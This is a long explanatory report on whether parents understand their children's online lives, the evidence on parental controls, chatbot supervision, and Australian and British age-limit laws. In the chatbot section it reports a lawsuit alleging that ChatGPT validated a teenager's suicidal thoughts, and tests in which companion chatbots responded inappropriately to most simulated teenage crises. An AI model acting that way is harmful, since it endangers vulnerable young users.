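Ouders & Onderwijs, a Dutch organisation for parents of schoolchildren, surveyed 975 parents for *De Staat van de Ouder 2026* (2026). Of those with a child in primary school, 25% said their child had better digital skills than they did, compared with 53% of those with a child in secondary school. Among parents who felt surpassed, 58% wanted to improve their own skills.

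British parents described feeling outdone by their children online in 15 focus groups and ten interviews that Ipsos held for the government in spring 2025. One parent of a teenager, quoted in DSIT's *Parental Media Literacy* (2025), said it "bothers me that they teach me what to do online". Ipsos had classed this parent as having higher digital media literacy, based on the parent's own confidence, so confident parents can feel outdone too. Participants also thought that children who handled devices well might fail to recognise risks.

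The American writer Marc Prensky named this belief in 2001, when he called young people who grow up with digital technology "digital natives". The idea is that they pick up its language like a mother tongue. Researchers have disputed it ever since, and the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) offers a way to test it. ICILS gives computer tasks to students in their eighth year of school, mostly aged 13 or 14. The 2023 round covered more than 130,000 students in 35 education systems, according to *ICILS 2023 International Report results and resources now available online* (2024), published by IEA, the association that runs the study. Just under half reached the second of the study's four levels, at which students can gather information and make simple documents when the task is basic and explicit.

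The students did very well on some tasks and badly on others, as Fraillon (2026), in *Digital Natives*, sets out. These are international averages.

| Task in ICILS 2023 | Students who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Open at least one of two specified links | 94% |
| Download a file from a chat message | 87% |
| Give one reason to trust or distrust a crowd-sourced website | 32% |
| Describe one way to check that a website is reliable | 24% |
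| Find one piece of evidence that two articles differ in bias | 19% |
| Spot one sign that a site advertising a product may not be credible | 16% |
| Describe two ways to check that a website is reliable | 4% |

84% of the students believed they could judge at least moderately well whether to trust information on the internet. Their confidence had some basis, since students in more confident countries also did slightly better on these tasks. But three quarters of students could not describe any way to check a website. Most of them used the internet fluently but lacked the judgement that a parent might assume came with it.

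Students' skills did not improve with more exposure either. In seven countries with comparable results for 2013 and 2023, the share of students who used computers at school every day rose by 39 percentage points on average, while the share who reached the second level fell by 11 points. Schools changed in many other ways over those ten years, including during the pandemic, so these figures do not show that computers made students worse. They also leave out the hours students spend on their phones at home. Still, if growing up with technology were enough to teach people to use it well, scores should have risen.

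In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 52% of teenagers said they were confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of that group failed to identify an AI-generated image. About one teenager in eight was therefore both confident and wrong. Without the results for less confident teenagers, it is hard to say whether confidence was a useful guide to ability, and a single image is a limited test.

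Parents took neither test, so none of this shows that they would do better. *Digitale Competentie van Nederlanders op basis van vaardigheden, kennis en prestatie* (2025), by van Oosten, Korderijnk and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, comes closer to a direct comparison. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to 2,417 Dutch people aged 10 to 94, asking them to rate their own skills, answer 31 factual questions and complete short tasks. Children were among the groups most likely to have poor digital competence, along with the elderly, people with little education or low literacy, and people without work.

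That result is almost the reverse of what the digital-native idea predicts, although the test put children at a slight disadvantage. One of its 11 areas covers skills such as arranging healthcare and dealing with the authorities online, which few 12-year-olds have needed. The sample also didn't pair parents with their own children, so it cannot show how often children are more skilled than their own parents.

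The Dutch parents who feel surpassed are probably thinking of how quickly a teenager installs an app or finds a setting, and they may still be right about that. EU Kids Online likewise found that children reported fairly strong technical skills but a weaker ability to evaluate information and understand how algorithms shape what they see.

### Which parents lag, and whether the gap is closing

Who lags most depends on the measure. On skill, the clearest difference is by education. Van Oosten and colleagues found lower competence among less educated adults. Earlier research that Helsper and colleagues review found that less educated and less skilled parents were less likely to guide their children's internet use and less consistent when they did. In the British focus groups, one parent with lower digital media literacy relied on the filter that came with the home internet connection and did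 not know how to turn it on or off.

Parents' answers also varied with income. In the Pew survey, 56% of parents in higher-income households had talked to their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% in households earning less than $30,000 a year. Higher-income parents were also more likely to say that their teenager used chatbots. They may be better informed, or their teenagers may just use chatbots more.

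In the British survey, 44% of mothers were very confident that they knew which platforms their child used, compared with 36% of fathers. When parents who were fairly confident are included, the figures are about the same, at 81% of fathers and 79% of mothers. Perhaps mothers know more, or perhaps fathers are just less inclined to choose the highest rating.

The age of the child makes a larger difference. The share of Dutch parents who feel surpassed roughly doubles between primary and secondary school. Ouders & Onderwijs notes that parents also find it harder to see what older children do online, because teenagers use their phones more independently and share less. A parent whose own knowledge has not declined may therefore oversee a child well at nine but poorly at fourteen.

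Some people who grew up online are already parents. Somebody who was 15 in 2000 turned 41 in 2026 and may well have a teenager. Yet more than half of Dutch parents with a child in secondary school still feel outdone. The proportion might have been even higher ten years ago, when fewer parents had grown up online, but none of these surveys has tracked the gap between parents and their own children by repeating the same questions over the years. The Amsterdam researchers plan six rounds, which should at least show whether adults and children are converging in skill. The 2025 report covers the first round.

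The gap may not disappear on its own. A mother who spent her teens in chat rooms knows how strangers behave there, and that knowledge is still useful. But AI chatbots reached her and her daughter at the same time, and the daughter may have had more time to use them. Changes in the law can also reduce what parents know, as happened in Australia, where parental awareness fell after the minimum-age rule took effect. Even skilled parents have to look or ask, and European parents seem to be asking less. In 2020, 66% of children told EU Kids Online that their parents talked to them about what they did online, compared with 50% in the latest survey. Over the same period, parents came to rely more on technical controls.

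## Studies of parental controls and parents' rules

Technical controls appeal to parents partly because they seem to require little understanding. A mother who cannot tell what her daughter sees on an app can still block it at night or ban it. It is hard to tell how much such limits make up for what she doesn't know, because parents who set controls and rules differ in many other ways from parents who don't.

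### Enabling and restricting

*Maximizing opportunities and minimizing risks for children online* (Livingstone, Ólafsson and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 2015 survey of 6,400 European parents that Helsper and colleagues later used to study parents' worries. The division into enabling and restrictive mediation comes from this analysis. Parents who talked to their children about the internet also tended to check up on them afterwards, install filters and be asked for help, but bans and permission rules did not fit this pattern.

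The parents also reported how often their child did each of 17 online activities, from schoolwork to chat rooms, and how many of ten risks the child had encountered in the past year. Livingstone and colleagues call the activities opportunities. The table shows their model's predictions for families with different approaches, in standard deviations above or below the average. "High" and "low" mean the 75th and 25th percentiles.

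| Parents' approach | Opportunities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| High enabling, low restriction | +0.62 | +0.42 |
| Low on both | +0.13 | +0.04 |
| High on both | −0.35 | −0.16 |
| Low enabling, high restriction | −0.53 | −0.31 |

No combination was associated with both more opportunities and fewer risks. Livingstone and colleagues don't see this as an argument against enabling mediation, because encountering a risk doesn't always cause harm. A child who sees something nasty and knows what to do about it may be better prepared afterwards.

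They also conclude that less skilled families prefer restriction, but restriction is mostly linked to the child's skill. For each extra point parents gave their child's skill on a five-point scale, they scored 0.7 points lower on restriction, also out of five. The parents' own skill was barely related to restriction once the researchers accounted for country, though more skilled parents did somewhat more enabling. Parents may be restricting children who aren't ready, which would be sensible.

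These findings do not show that enabling mediation exposes children to risks or that restriction protects them, because parents reported only the risks they knew about. A parent who talks to her son and checks his messages will discover more of what happens to him, while one who bans most things may hear less. Restrictive parents did report fewer requests for help from their children. The same pattern could therefore appear even if both groups of children had encountered the same risks.

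The causation could also be reversed, if parents start giving safety advice after something has gone wrong. The link between restriction and opportunities comes partly from the questions themselves, because a parent who never lets her child into chat rooms will report that the child doesn't visit them. Livingstone and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey of parents cannot show what causes what.

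### How many parents use the controls

In 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an American non-profit, and Ipsos surveyed 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17. *Parents are worried about their kids' smartphone use* (Greenfield, 2025) reports that 47% of parents were fully using the controls available to them. But it gives the same figure for parents who use controls on smartphones, so "fully" may be too strong, since a parent who has set only one time limit also uses controls. About half of parents used controls on tablets and 35% on game consoles. TikTok paid for part of the study, though FOSI says it had no influence on the research.

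Far fewer families seem to use the supervision tools inside individual apps. In early figures for Snapchat and Discord, less than 1% of minors were under supervision. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate that the company's data showed people in virtual reality "overwhelmingly don't use parental supervision tools". FOSI's figures are higher partly because a parent can set up a phone once, but has to set up supervision separately for each company's apps. Parents may also tell a pollster that they use controls they set up years ago and have forgotten.

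Uptake may be rising. In May 2026 Meta announced that the number of American teenagers under supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year. But Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* gives no number for either year. The claim would fit a rise from 1% of teenagers to just over 2%, or from 20% to just over 40%. Only Meta knows which is closer, and a sceptical reader would assume that the share is low.

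One reason for low uptake may be the number of settings. Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families, had a researcher open accounts as an adult and as a 13-year-old and try every option. *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026) counts 747 tools on eight platforms, up from 121 on the same platforms in 2023. The rise is smaller than it looks, because Parent Zone now counts each option in a bundle separately. Most of the growth also came from tools for users in general, such as blocking and muting, rather than tools for parents.

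Finding and switching on all the tools took the researcher three and a half hours, half as long as in 2023. That averages less than 20 seconds per tool, which is too little time to decide whether to use it. She could not access the parental tools on X. The company asks for the parent's identity document and the child's birth certificate, and warns that processing can take 60 days.

Parents who have trouble setting up parental controls often ask their children for help, but a child who helps to install a filter will probably also know how to get around it. Stephen Balkam, FOSI's chief executive, told Greenfield that in an earlier survey many parents admitted asking for such help, which "upends the whole notion of what parental controls means".

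### What happens when parents do use them

*Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (2023), a rapid evidence review, covered 40 studies and found no consistent benefit. Some studies linked the tools to better outcomes for children, some to worse ones, and others to little or no change. Most such studies compare families who chose controls with families who didn't, so they have the same weakness as the European survey.

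Randomly choosing which parents get help avoids that weakness. *Parental monitoring and children's internet use* (Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2020) reports an experiment that did this with about 7,700 parents in Chile. Some parents received weekly text messages about how much their child had used the internet, and others received encouragement and help to install parental control software. Children whose parents received these messages used the internet 6% to 10% less, but help with the software had no significant effect.

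That result bears on whether a tool can replace understanding. The messages gave parents information they lacked and required no technical skill, so parents could act on it with whatever authority they already had at home. The software gave them more control over the internet connection, but they still had to install it, choose the settings and keep it running. The experiment doesn't show that software fails when parents use it properly, because parents who were offered help may not have done so. It also measured the amount of internet use, and a child who spends 8% less time online may be no safer.

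Evidence on filters is also discouraging. Przybylski and Nash's *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018) compared what European and British parents said about filters with what their children said they had seen. They estimated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from encountering sexual material. The study was observational, and parents who had already found a problem may have been more likely to install a filter, which would make filters look less useful than they are. Still, having a filter is probably not a good enough reason for a parent to stop worrying.

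Rules seem to do better in at least one study, in which Miltuze, Sebre and Martinsone (2020) followed families for a year and linked parental restrictions to less compulsive internet use when the restrictions were consistent and appropriate. Parents need some idea of what an app is for to judge which limits are appropriate, and they have to notice when children break those limits to enforce them consistently.

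Time limits are the simplest rule to understand, but minutes are a proxy for what parents care about. A limit treats an hour spent messaging friends the same as an hour a girl spends comparing herself with models. Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes studies in which researchers asked young adults to cut their social media use to 30 minutes a day. Most did not manage it, and those who cut back felt no better than people who carried on as usual. A 13-year-old might respond differently, since these were adults with no parent supervising them, and many had no particular wish to change.

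### Meta's own study of supervision

Unlike most researchers, Meta can compare what families report with what its servers record. In a study called Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), it worked with the University of Chicago to survey about 1,000 American teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. Meta did not publish the results, but plaintiffs' lawyers obtained them and presented them to juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico in 2026.

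One of those lawyers, Rachel Lanier, described the exhibit to the US Senate. According to *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026), an internal report from March 2024, marked as work in progress, found no association between parents' supervision and how attentive or self-controlled teenagers felt about their social media use. Supervision meant following the teenagers on social media, monitoring their accounts and setting rules. When the researchers then looked at what the teenagers had done on Instagram, they found that those whose parents monitored their accounts spent more time there and scored higher on a measure of potentially problematic use.

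Lanier, who represents families against Meta, interprets the figures to mean that the platform's design "overwhelms their efforts entirely". But the figures could also mean that parents step in when a child already has a problem. Suppose one girl spends three hours a day on Instagram and another spends one hour. The first girl's parents start supervising her and get her down to two hours, while the second girl's parents see no need to supervise. The supervised girl still uses Instagram twice as much as the unsupervised one, even though supervision cut her use by a third.

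New Mexico's own expert witness, the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke, gave testimony that fits this explanation. The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports her saying that parents of heavy users were more often "getting in there and trying to supervise" than other parents. She was rebutting the idea that children overuse social media because their parents neglect them. MYST is good evidence against that idea, but much weaker evidence that supervision doesn't work. The results the lawyers quoted compare supervised teenagers with unsupervised ones, though researchers could also compare each teenager's use before and after the parents stepped in, because the study followed the same families for a school year.

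According to The American Bazaar, Meta's lawyers replied that the study measured whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted. That is fair for the first result, since feeling inattentive is not a diagnosis. It applies less well to the recorded activity, although hours on an app don't establish addiction either. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that he remembered nothing specific about MYST beyond its name, but a document seemed to show that he had approved it.

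In FOSI's survey, by contrast, parents who reported less screen time for their children were more likely to have installed controls. Perhaps controls on a whole device work better than following a teenager on Instagram. But the survey relied on parents' estimates, and a parent who has set a two-hour limit may report two hours because she assumes the limit works. Children in the survey reported many online activities at much higher rates than parents thought.

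In a response to the lawsuits, Meta says a teenager's experience of social media can depend on "how much parental involvement there is". Meta's own study of this question, MYST, doesn't refute that, but it found no sign that parental supervision went with greater self-control. Meta did not make the study public, though parents deciding whether to rely on supervision might have wanted to know the result.

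### Parental controls on chatbots

A chatbot is harder to supervise than a video feed, because it writes a new answer each time and nobody can check the content in advance. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. The company introduced parental controls the following month. At launch they worked like this:

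1. The parent sends an invitation from her own ChatGPT account, and the teenager accepts it. The teenager can later break the link, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.
2. Linking the accounts switches on stricter content rules for the teenager, which cover graphic material and sexual, romantic or violent role-play, for example.
3. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice, image generation and the chatbot's memory of past conversations.
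4. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm. If it finds any, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The parent does not get to read the conversations.

Meta added parental supervision to its Meta AI app in October 2026. Parents can see the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta Expands Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that parents can also restrict what their teenagers do in the app.

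These controls spare parents from reading thousands of messages, but parents still have a lot to do. A parent first has to know that her child uses a chatbot, which many parents don't know, and which one. She needs the child's agreement to link the accounts. If she sees "health" in a list of topics, she has to work out whether it refers to biology homework, a sore knee or an eating disorder. If an alert arrives, she has to decide what to say to a frightened teenager that evening, with little idea of what the chatbot has already told him.

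The controls are also easy to avoid. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, tested ChatGPT's version soon after its launch in 2025 and got around it in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he wrote about self-harm from a supervised account, the alert took about a day to reach the parent, which is a long time in an emergency. One test is weak evidence of how often alerts fail, and OpenAI may have improved them since.

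Better evidence is scarce. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most of the risks in those studies, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few of them and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of whether children were safer.

Saha and colleagues also describe a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed about a third of risky interactions between young people and AI. In another test, companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and directed the user to relevant support in only 10%. Neither test covered parental alerts, but these alerts depend on software that can recognise danger in a conversation.

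Suppose software with an error rate like that monitors 1,000 teenagers with linked accounts, 20 of whom are in serious danger. If it misses one in three, it will flag about 13 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, it will produce about 20 false alarms, more than the number of real ones. Staff who read the flagged conversations can remove many of the false alarms, but they never see the seven teenagers the software missed. The parents of those seven hear nothing and may take that as good news, whereas the parents of an unsupervised teenager at least know that nobody is watching.

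### Defaults and the case against watching

Even an unreliable default can protect more children than a reliable tool that few parents switch on. Suppose that 5 parents in 100 switch on an optional tool that always works, while 90 in 100 keep a default that works half the time. The optional tool protects 5 children and the default protects 45. Lewis Mitchell, a data scientist at Adelaide University, says in AusSMC's *Will Meta's changes really protect young users?* that opt-out settings are "much more effective than opt-in". But he warns that Meta's limits on data access will make it hard for scientists to measure the effects of its changes.

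Parent Zone notes a move among the platforms it tested towards turning protections on by default. For example, Instagram's Teen Accounts, introduced in 2024, switch on a set of protections automatically, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. But a father who doesn't know what a setting does has little basis for refusing when his daughter says all her friends have turned it off, so she has most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though he has the formal authority.

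Defaults also help only if the company chooses sensible ones and makes them work. *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* (Duffy, 2026) covers a report that found widespread failures. A parent who relies on a default can't easily tell when it has failed, so someone with more expertise has to test it.

Supervision can also do harm when it works as intended. Saha and colleagues note that early research on children's online safety emphasised parental controls and monitoring, while later work argued that restrictive approaches undermine young people's autonomy and trust. In *Safety vs. surveillance* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues read 736 reviews that children had written of parental control apps, and 76% gave the app one star. Many complained that the apps invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. Children who are content with such an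 app seldom review it, so the percentage doesn't represent the views of children in general, but the complaints are plausible.

Loss of trust affects a child's safety as well as happiness, because parents often learn the most from what the child chooses to tell them. In FOSI's survey, 89% of children said they would feel comfortable turning to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. Covert monitoring could make children less willing to do so and reveal only what happens on one account. Showing parents the topics of a child's conversations, but not the conversations themselves, is a reasonable compromise for most families. For a gay teenager with hostile parents, though, even a list of topics could be dangerous, and a distress alert may go to the person causing the distress.

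A parent can also get some of the information without software. Balkam suggests that before allowing a teenager onto Instagram, a parent should ask her to show how she would set up the privacy settings. Asking takes no technical skill, and the parent learns something about both the app and the child's judgement. This works best with a child who wants to cooperate, because one who doesn't can show the parent a private account and hide a second one.

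## Laws in operation: age limits and rules on design

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to find and close accounts held by children under 16, including second accounts that parents may not know about. No other country had tried this nationally, so Australia offers the first real test of moving oversight from parents to companies.

### What the platforms must do

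The Australian rule covers only accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch videos or read public posts without logging in. Shortly before the law took effect, the regulator, eSafety, named ten services that in its view met the legal definition: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The rule does not cover online games or messaging services such as WhatsApp. Parents cannot give their child permission to have an account, according to *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. But neither parents nor children face any penalty if a child has one.

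Under the rule as written, a mother can consent to the app without understanding it, finding a menu or reading a privacy notice.

Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, but the law doesn't list the steps. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, note that platforms may choose their own methods of age assurance if these are effective and proportionate. In guidance summarised in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator told platforms to find and remove existing under-16 accounts, stop children from changing their listed age or opening new accounts, and handle reports and appeals fairly. It also warned that asking users their age was not enough. Platforms cannot demand government identity documents, because of privacy concerns.

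"Reasonable steps" is a standard for a company's effort, which is hard for outsiders to see. A 13-year-old having a TikTok account doesn't prove that TikTok broke the law. The regulator also has to show that the company could reasonably have done more, which takes some knowledge of how age checks work.

Suppose a platform estimates ages from selfies, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If it accepts everyone who looks 16 or over, it accepts about 25% of children who have just turned 15 and rejects about 25% of those who have just turned 17. If it raises the pass mark to 18, it accepts only about 2% of the 15-year-olds but rejects about 75% of the 17-year-olds, who then need another way to prove their age. A company could defend either setting as reasonable. An official who hasn't seen the error rates can't tell whether the company chose its pass mark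 to spare older teenagers trouble or to keep younger ones on the app. A government trial of age-assurance products measured how accurate such software is, but accuracy alone doesn't determine where the pass mark should be.

### What changed in three months

The regulator is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It followed up with 1,021 of these families in March and April 2026, and analysed data from the 803 whose child was still under 16.

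| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on an age-restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used an age-restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

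Accounts fell by about a fifth, but use hardly fell. About one child in eight no longer had an account, but most of these children kept using the platforms, either logged out or through someone else's account. Only 3% of all the children had lost their accounts and stayed off the platforms for the four weeks before the survey. Another 5% had an account after the law took effect but not before.

Losing an account may still benefit a child, since strangers cannot message someone who is logged out. But she also loses the protective default settings that platforms give teenagers' accounts, because the platform can no longer identify her as a teenager.

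Half of the children who still had an account (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age. The other reasons they gave were less common:

- The account listed their age as 16 or above (37.1%).
- The platform's check got their age wrong (18.2%).
- They used another trick, such as make-up or somebody else's identity document (12.0%).
- A parent helped them get around the restriction (10.9%).
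- They used a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country (7.4%).

Children could give several reasons, and different ones for different platforms. A child whom Snapchat had checked still counts towards the 50.2% if YouTube had not checked them. The share who had not been asked was lower on individual platforms, ranging from 28% on Facebook to 49% on YouTube, but that is still a lot of children for a company to overlook.

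The eSafety Commissioner treats a false listed age as an attempt to bypass the law, but many of the false ages may have been entered before the law existed. A girl who joined at 10 in 2022 by claiming to be 13 had a listed age of 16 by December 2025, when she was really 13, so she didn't need to do anything further. The figure for VPN use was also low, but children had little reason to use a VPN while the platforms left their accounts alone, and more of them might do so if the checks improved.

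Account closures are easy for companies to count and for ministers to announce, but they do not show how many children still have an account. By July 2026, platforms had closed 5 million Australian accounts since the law took effect, according to government figures reported in Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and barely half of them had an account before the law. The total must include a great many spare or abandoned accounts, and perhaps some belonging to older users. Among the surveyed children who had an account before the law, about a third said they had lost at least one, but about 70% still had an account three months later.

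### Why fewer parents knew

The rise in unaware parents is the most awkward result for a law meant to help families. The share of parents who were certain that their child had used social media fell from 67.6% to 52.2%. The share who only thought so rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, but most of the drop in certainty reflects more parents being unaware.

The eSafety Commissioner suggests that children may be hiding their use, or that parents may assume the law has ended it. Publicity before December may also have made parents unusually attentive, and their awareness may then have returned to normal. Parents may also know more than they admit, because it is harder to tell a government survey that an 11-year-old is on Snapchat once the law says she shouldn't be, even if a parent won't be fined for it.

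Parents' awareness of their children's use of messaging, online games and chatbots did not change, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also reported fewer arguments about social media, but the children reported no decline. The parents may have reported fewer arguments only because they saw less of their children's social media use. Among parents whose 10- to 12-year-old used social media, 49.1% didn't know about it, up from 35.4%.

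The regulator found a statistically significant rise in the share of unaware parents only for girls and for the younger children, and suggests that these children may be hiding more. But the share also rose by about seven percentage points for boys and for 13- to 15-year-olds. The groups were small and the test of significance was strict, so the survey can't show that the problem is confined to girls or younger children.

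The law did make it easier for some parents to say no. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and some wrote that refusing had become simpler. Parents need no technical knowledge to benefit from this change. It helps most when they had already decided to refuse, and least when they wrongly believe the law has left them nothing to refuse.

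### How much the early figures can prove

The law took effect for every Australian under 16 on the same day, so the regulator had no control group. Some of the changes may be seasonal, because the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second did not. Children also reported their own use, and those who hide an account from their parents may not admit to it in a survey. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes plans to track some participants' phone use with software and to link their answers to school test results and health records. Another survey ran in June and July 2026, six months after the law took effect, and its results should show whether the platforms have become any stricter.

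Barnes and colleagues compared teenagers just under 16 with those who had just turned 16, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Their study, published in the *BMJ* in June 2026, followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 16 from just before the law until about three months after. Teenagers a few weeks short of 16 should resemble those a few weeks past it, except that the law applies only to the younger group. If the law works, social media use should jump at the 16th birthday.

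Barnes and colleagues found no clear jump in daily use at 16, but they had little chance of finding one. Only 87 participants were close enough to that age to enter the main comparison. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from minus 92 to plus 83, which rules out almost nothing. The study was designed to detect a difference of 45 points, far more than most public health laws could be expected to achieve.

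The simpler figures are more informative. Use of at least one restricted platform in the past week fell from 95% to 86% among 12- to 13-year-olds and from 98% to 89% among 14- to 15-year-olds. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- to 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, so the gap between them grew from 2 points to 20. This could be an early effect of the law or chance, since the older group had only 100 members. The study cannot support a headline such as Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026).

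The evidence on what platforms did is stronger because two separate samples agree. Most of the under-16s in the *BMJ* study who still used the platforms did so through their own accounts, and only 2% to 3% used a VPN or similar service. The age check they reported most often was a question about their age, which the regulator had already called insufficient. The regulator has some interest in blaming the platforms instead of the law it enforces, but the *BMJ* study, by university researchers, found much the same thing.

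When weak enforcement leaves teenagers on a platform, their presence may also draw back friends who had left. In *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) study how much Australian teenagers' compliance depends on their peers. One parent in the regulator's survey described a 14-year-old who left Snapchat when the law changed and enjoyed the break, then went back because her friends were still there. If the platforms had removed most of her friends in the same week, she might have stayed away.

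### Fines, lawsuits and a constitutional challenge

The Australian government responded with a bill in June 2026 that would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed it in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). The documents may prove more useful than the larger fine, because a regulator who can read what engineers told their managers about under-age accounts has a much better chance of telling a company that tried and failed from one that didn't try.

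The Australian government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026). Such a case would require a judge to decide what "reasonable steps" means, which would give the regulator and the platforms a clearer standard.

Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, also challenged the law itself. At a High Court hearing that ended on 4 November, they argued that the ban infringes the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Government lawyers listed seven risks from platform design, including addictive use, poor sleep, depression and suicidal thoughts. They called the burden on political communication "indirect in nature and modest in extent". Reddit's lawyer called the ban "ill-targeted" and said Reddit did not belong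 on the list. Associated Press expected the judges to take months to decide.

Both sides of that argument can use the poor results so far. If most children have kept their accounts, the law has done little either to silence them or to protect them. The judges have to weigh the harm to children's speech against the protection, although they are not experts in adolescent psychology or recommendation algorithms.

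### Britain's stricter age checks

Britain's standard is more demanding. Since July 2025, its Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom interprets this as a method that is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and it does not accept users' own statements of their age. An official can therefore reject the weakest checks without having to argue about what was reasonable.

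Barnes and colleagues cite falls of 30% to 50% in access to pornographic websites after the British checks began, a far larger change than Australia's. They also note that VPN subscriptions surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%. A visitor with a VPN can appear to be in another country, so some of the apparent fall may be people who kept visiting. Some may also be adults who stopped because they didn't want to show a pornography site their face or bank card. The traffic figures do not measure how many children the checks kept out.

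Ofcom's survey of children was less encouraging, finding that their exposure to harmful content had changed little. This could be true even if age checks on pornography sites are working well, because the most common kinds of harmful content, bullying and hateful material, often come from other teenagers on services that children may lawfully use, such as group chats.

British ministers nevertheless want to apply the stricter standard to their own ban for under-16s, which starts in May 2027. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, has contrasted "highly effective" checks with Australia's "reasonable steps", according to the news site GMX. The wording should help, but a regulator still has to find out whether platforms comply. The researcher Amrit Kaur Purba wrote of Australia that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one", in a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News'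 *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*.

### What a count of design changes measures

The best-known evidence that design duties work is Steve Wood's count of 128 changes at four large companies. The number of changes peaked in 2021, the year Britain's Age-Appropriate Design Code took full effect. That year TikTok made the accounts of under-16s private by default, and Instagram did the same for new users of that age in many countries. YouTube turned off autoplay by default for teenagers and set their uploads to private.

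These changes reached children whose parents had never heard of the code, and many also reached children outside Britain. The timing suggests that the code had an effect but doesn't prove it, because American legislators were also pressing the companies in 2021, and a former Facebook employee leaked internal research on teenagers that autumn. Under that pressure, the companies might have acted without a British rule, or they might have acted later and done less.

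The count's main weakness is that it gives every change the same weight. A default that makes millions of accounts private adds one to the total, and so does a break reminder that most teenagers dismiss. The count also depends on what companies choose to announce. One update split into five announcements counts five times, and quietly weakening a setting doesn't lower the total.

Posos Devrani argued in 2026 that a count of changes does not show that children are safer. The objection has become stronger since Wood's first count, because the most common change is now a tool that a parent or child has to operate. If a platform adds ten such tools and 1% of families use them, its count rises by ten, but the other 99% are no better protected. The regulator has made the company act, but most of the work of protecting children has returned to parents.

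A better measure would track the harm directly, such as the share of 13-year-olds who receive messages from unknown adults in a month, before and after a default setting changes. Outsiders cannot calculate that share from press releases, and the company, which can, has little reason to publish a result that makes the change look useless.

### Which rule is easier to oversee

A minimum age demands less of parents than any other rule, provided that platforms enforce it. If they don't, a parent may be worse off than before, because she believes the platform has solved a problem that is only hidden from her. Protective default settings help her even if she misunderstands them, and they give her no reason to think that her child has left the app.

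How easily a regulator can check compliance depends on how specific the rule is. An official with no technical training might have one afternoon to check a platform. If the law says that a 13-year-old's account must be private and closed to messages from strangers, she can open one and try to message it from an adult's account. If the law sets a minimum age of 16, she can test the sign-up page, but that won't show how many 13-year-olds already use the platform. To find that out, she would need a survey of several thousand families or the company's own records. If the law tells the company to assess and reduce all risks to children, she will spend the afternoon reading the company's description of its own work, and will need considerable expertise to notice what it has left out.

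Specific rules about default settings require the least understanding from the people who enforce them. They require more from legislators, who have to know which settings matter, and they don't cover dangers that legislators didn't anticipate. A broad duty covers new dangers, but only as well as the regulator can recognise them. Most countries will probably need both, with specific rules covering routine cases.

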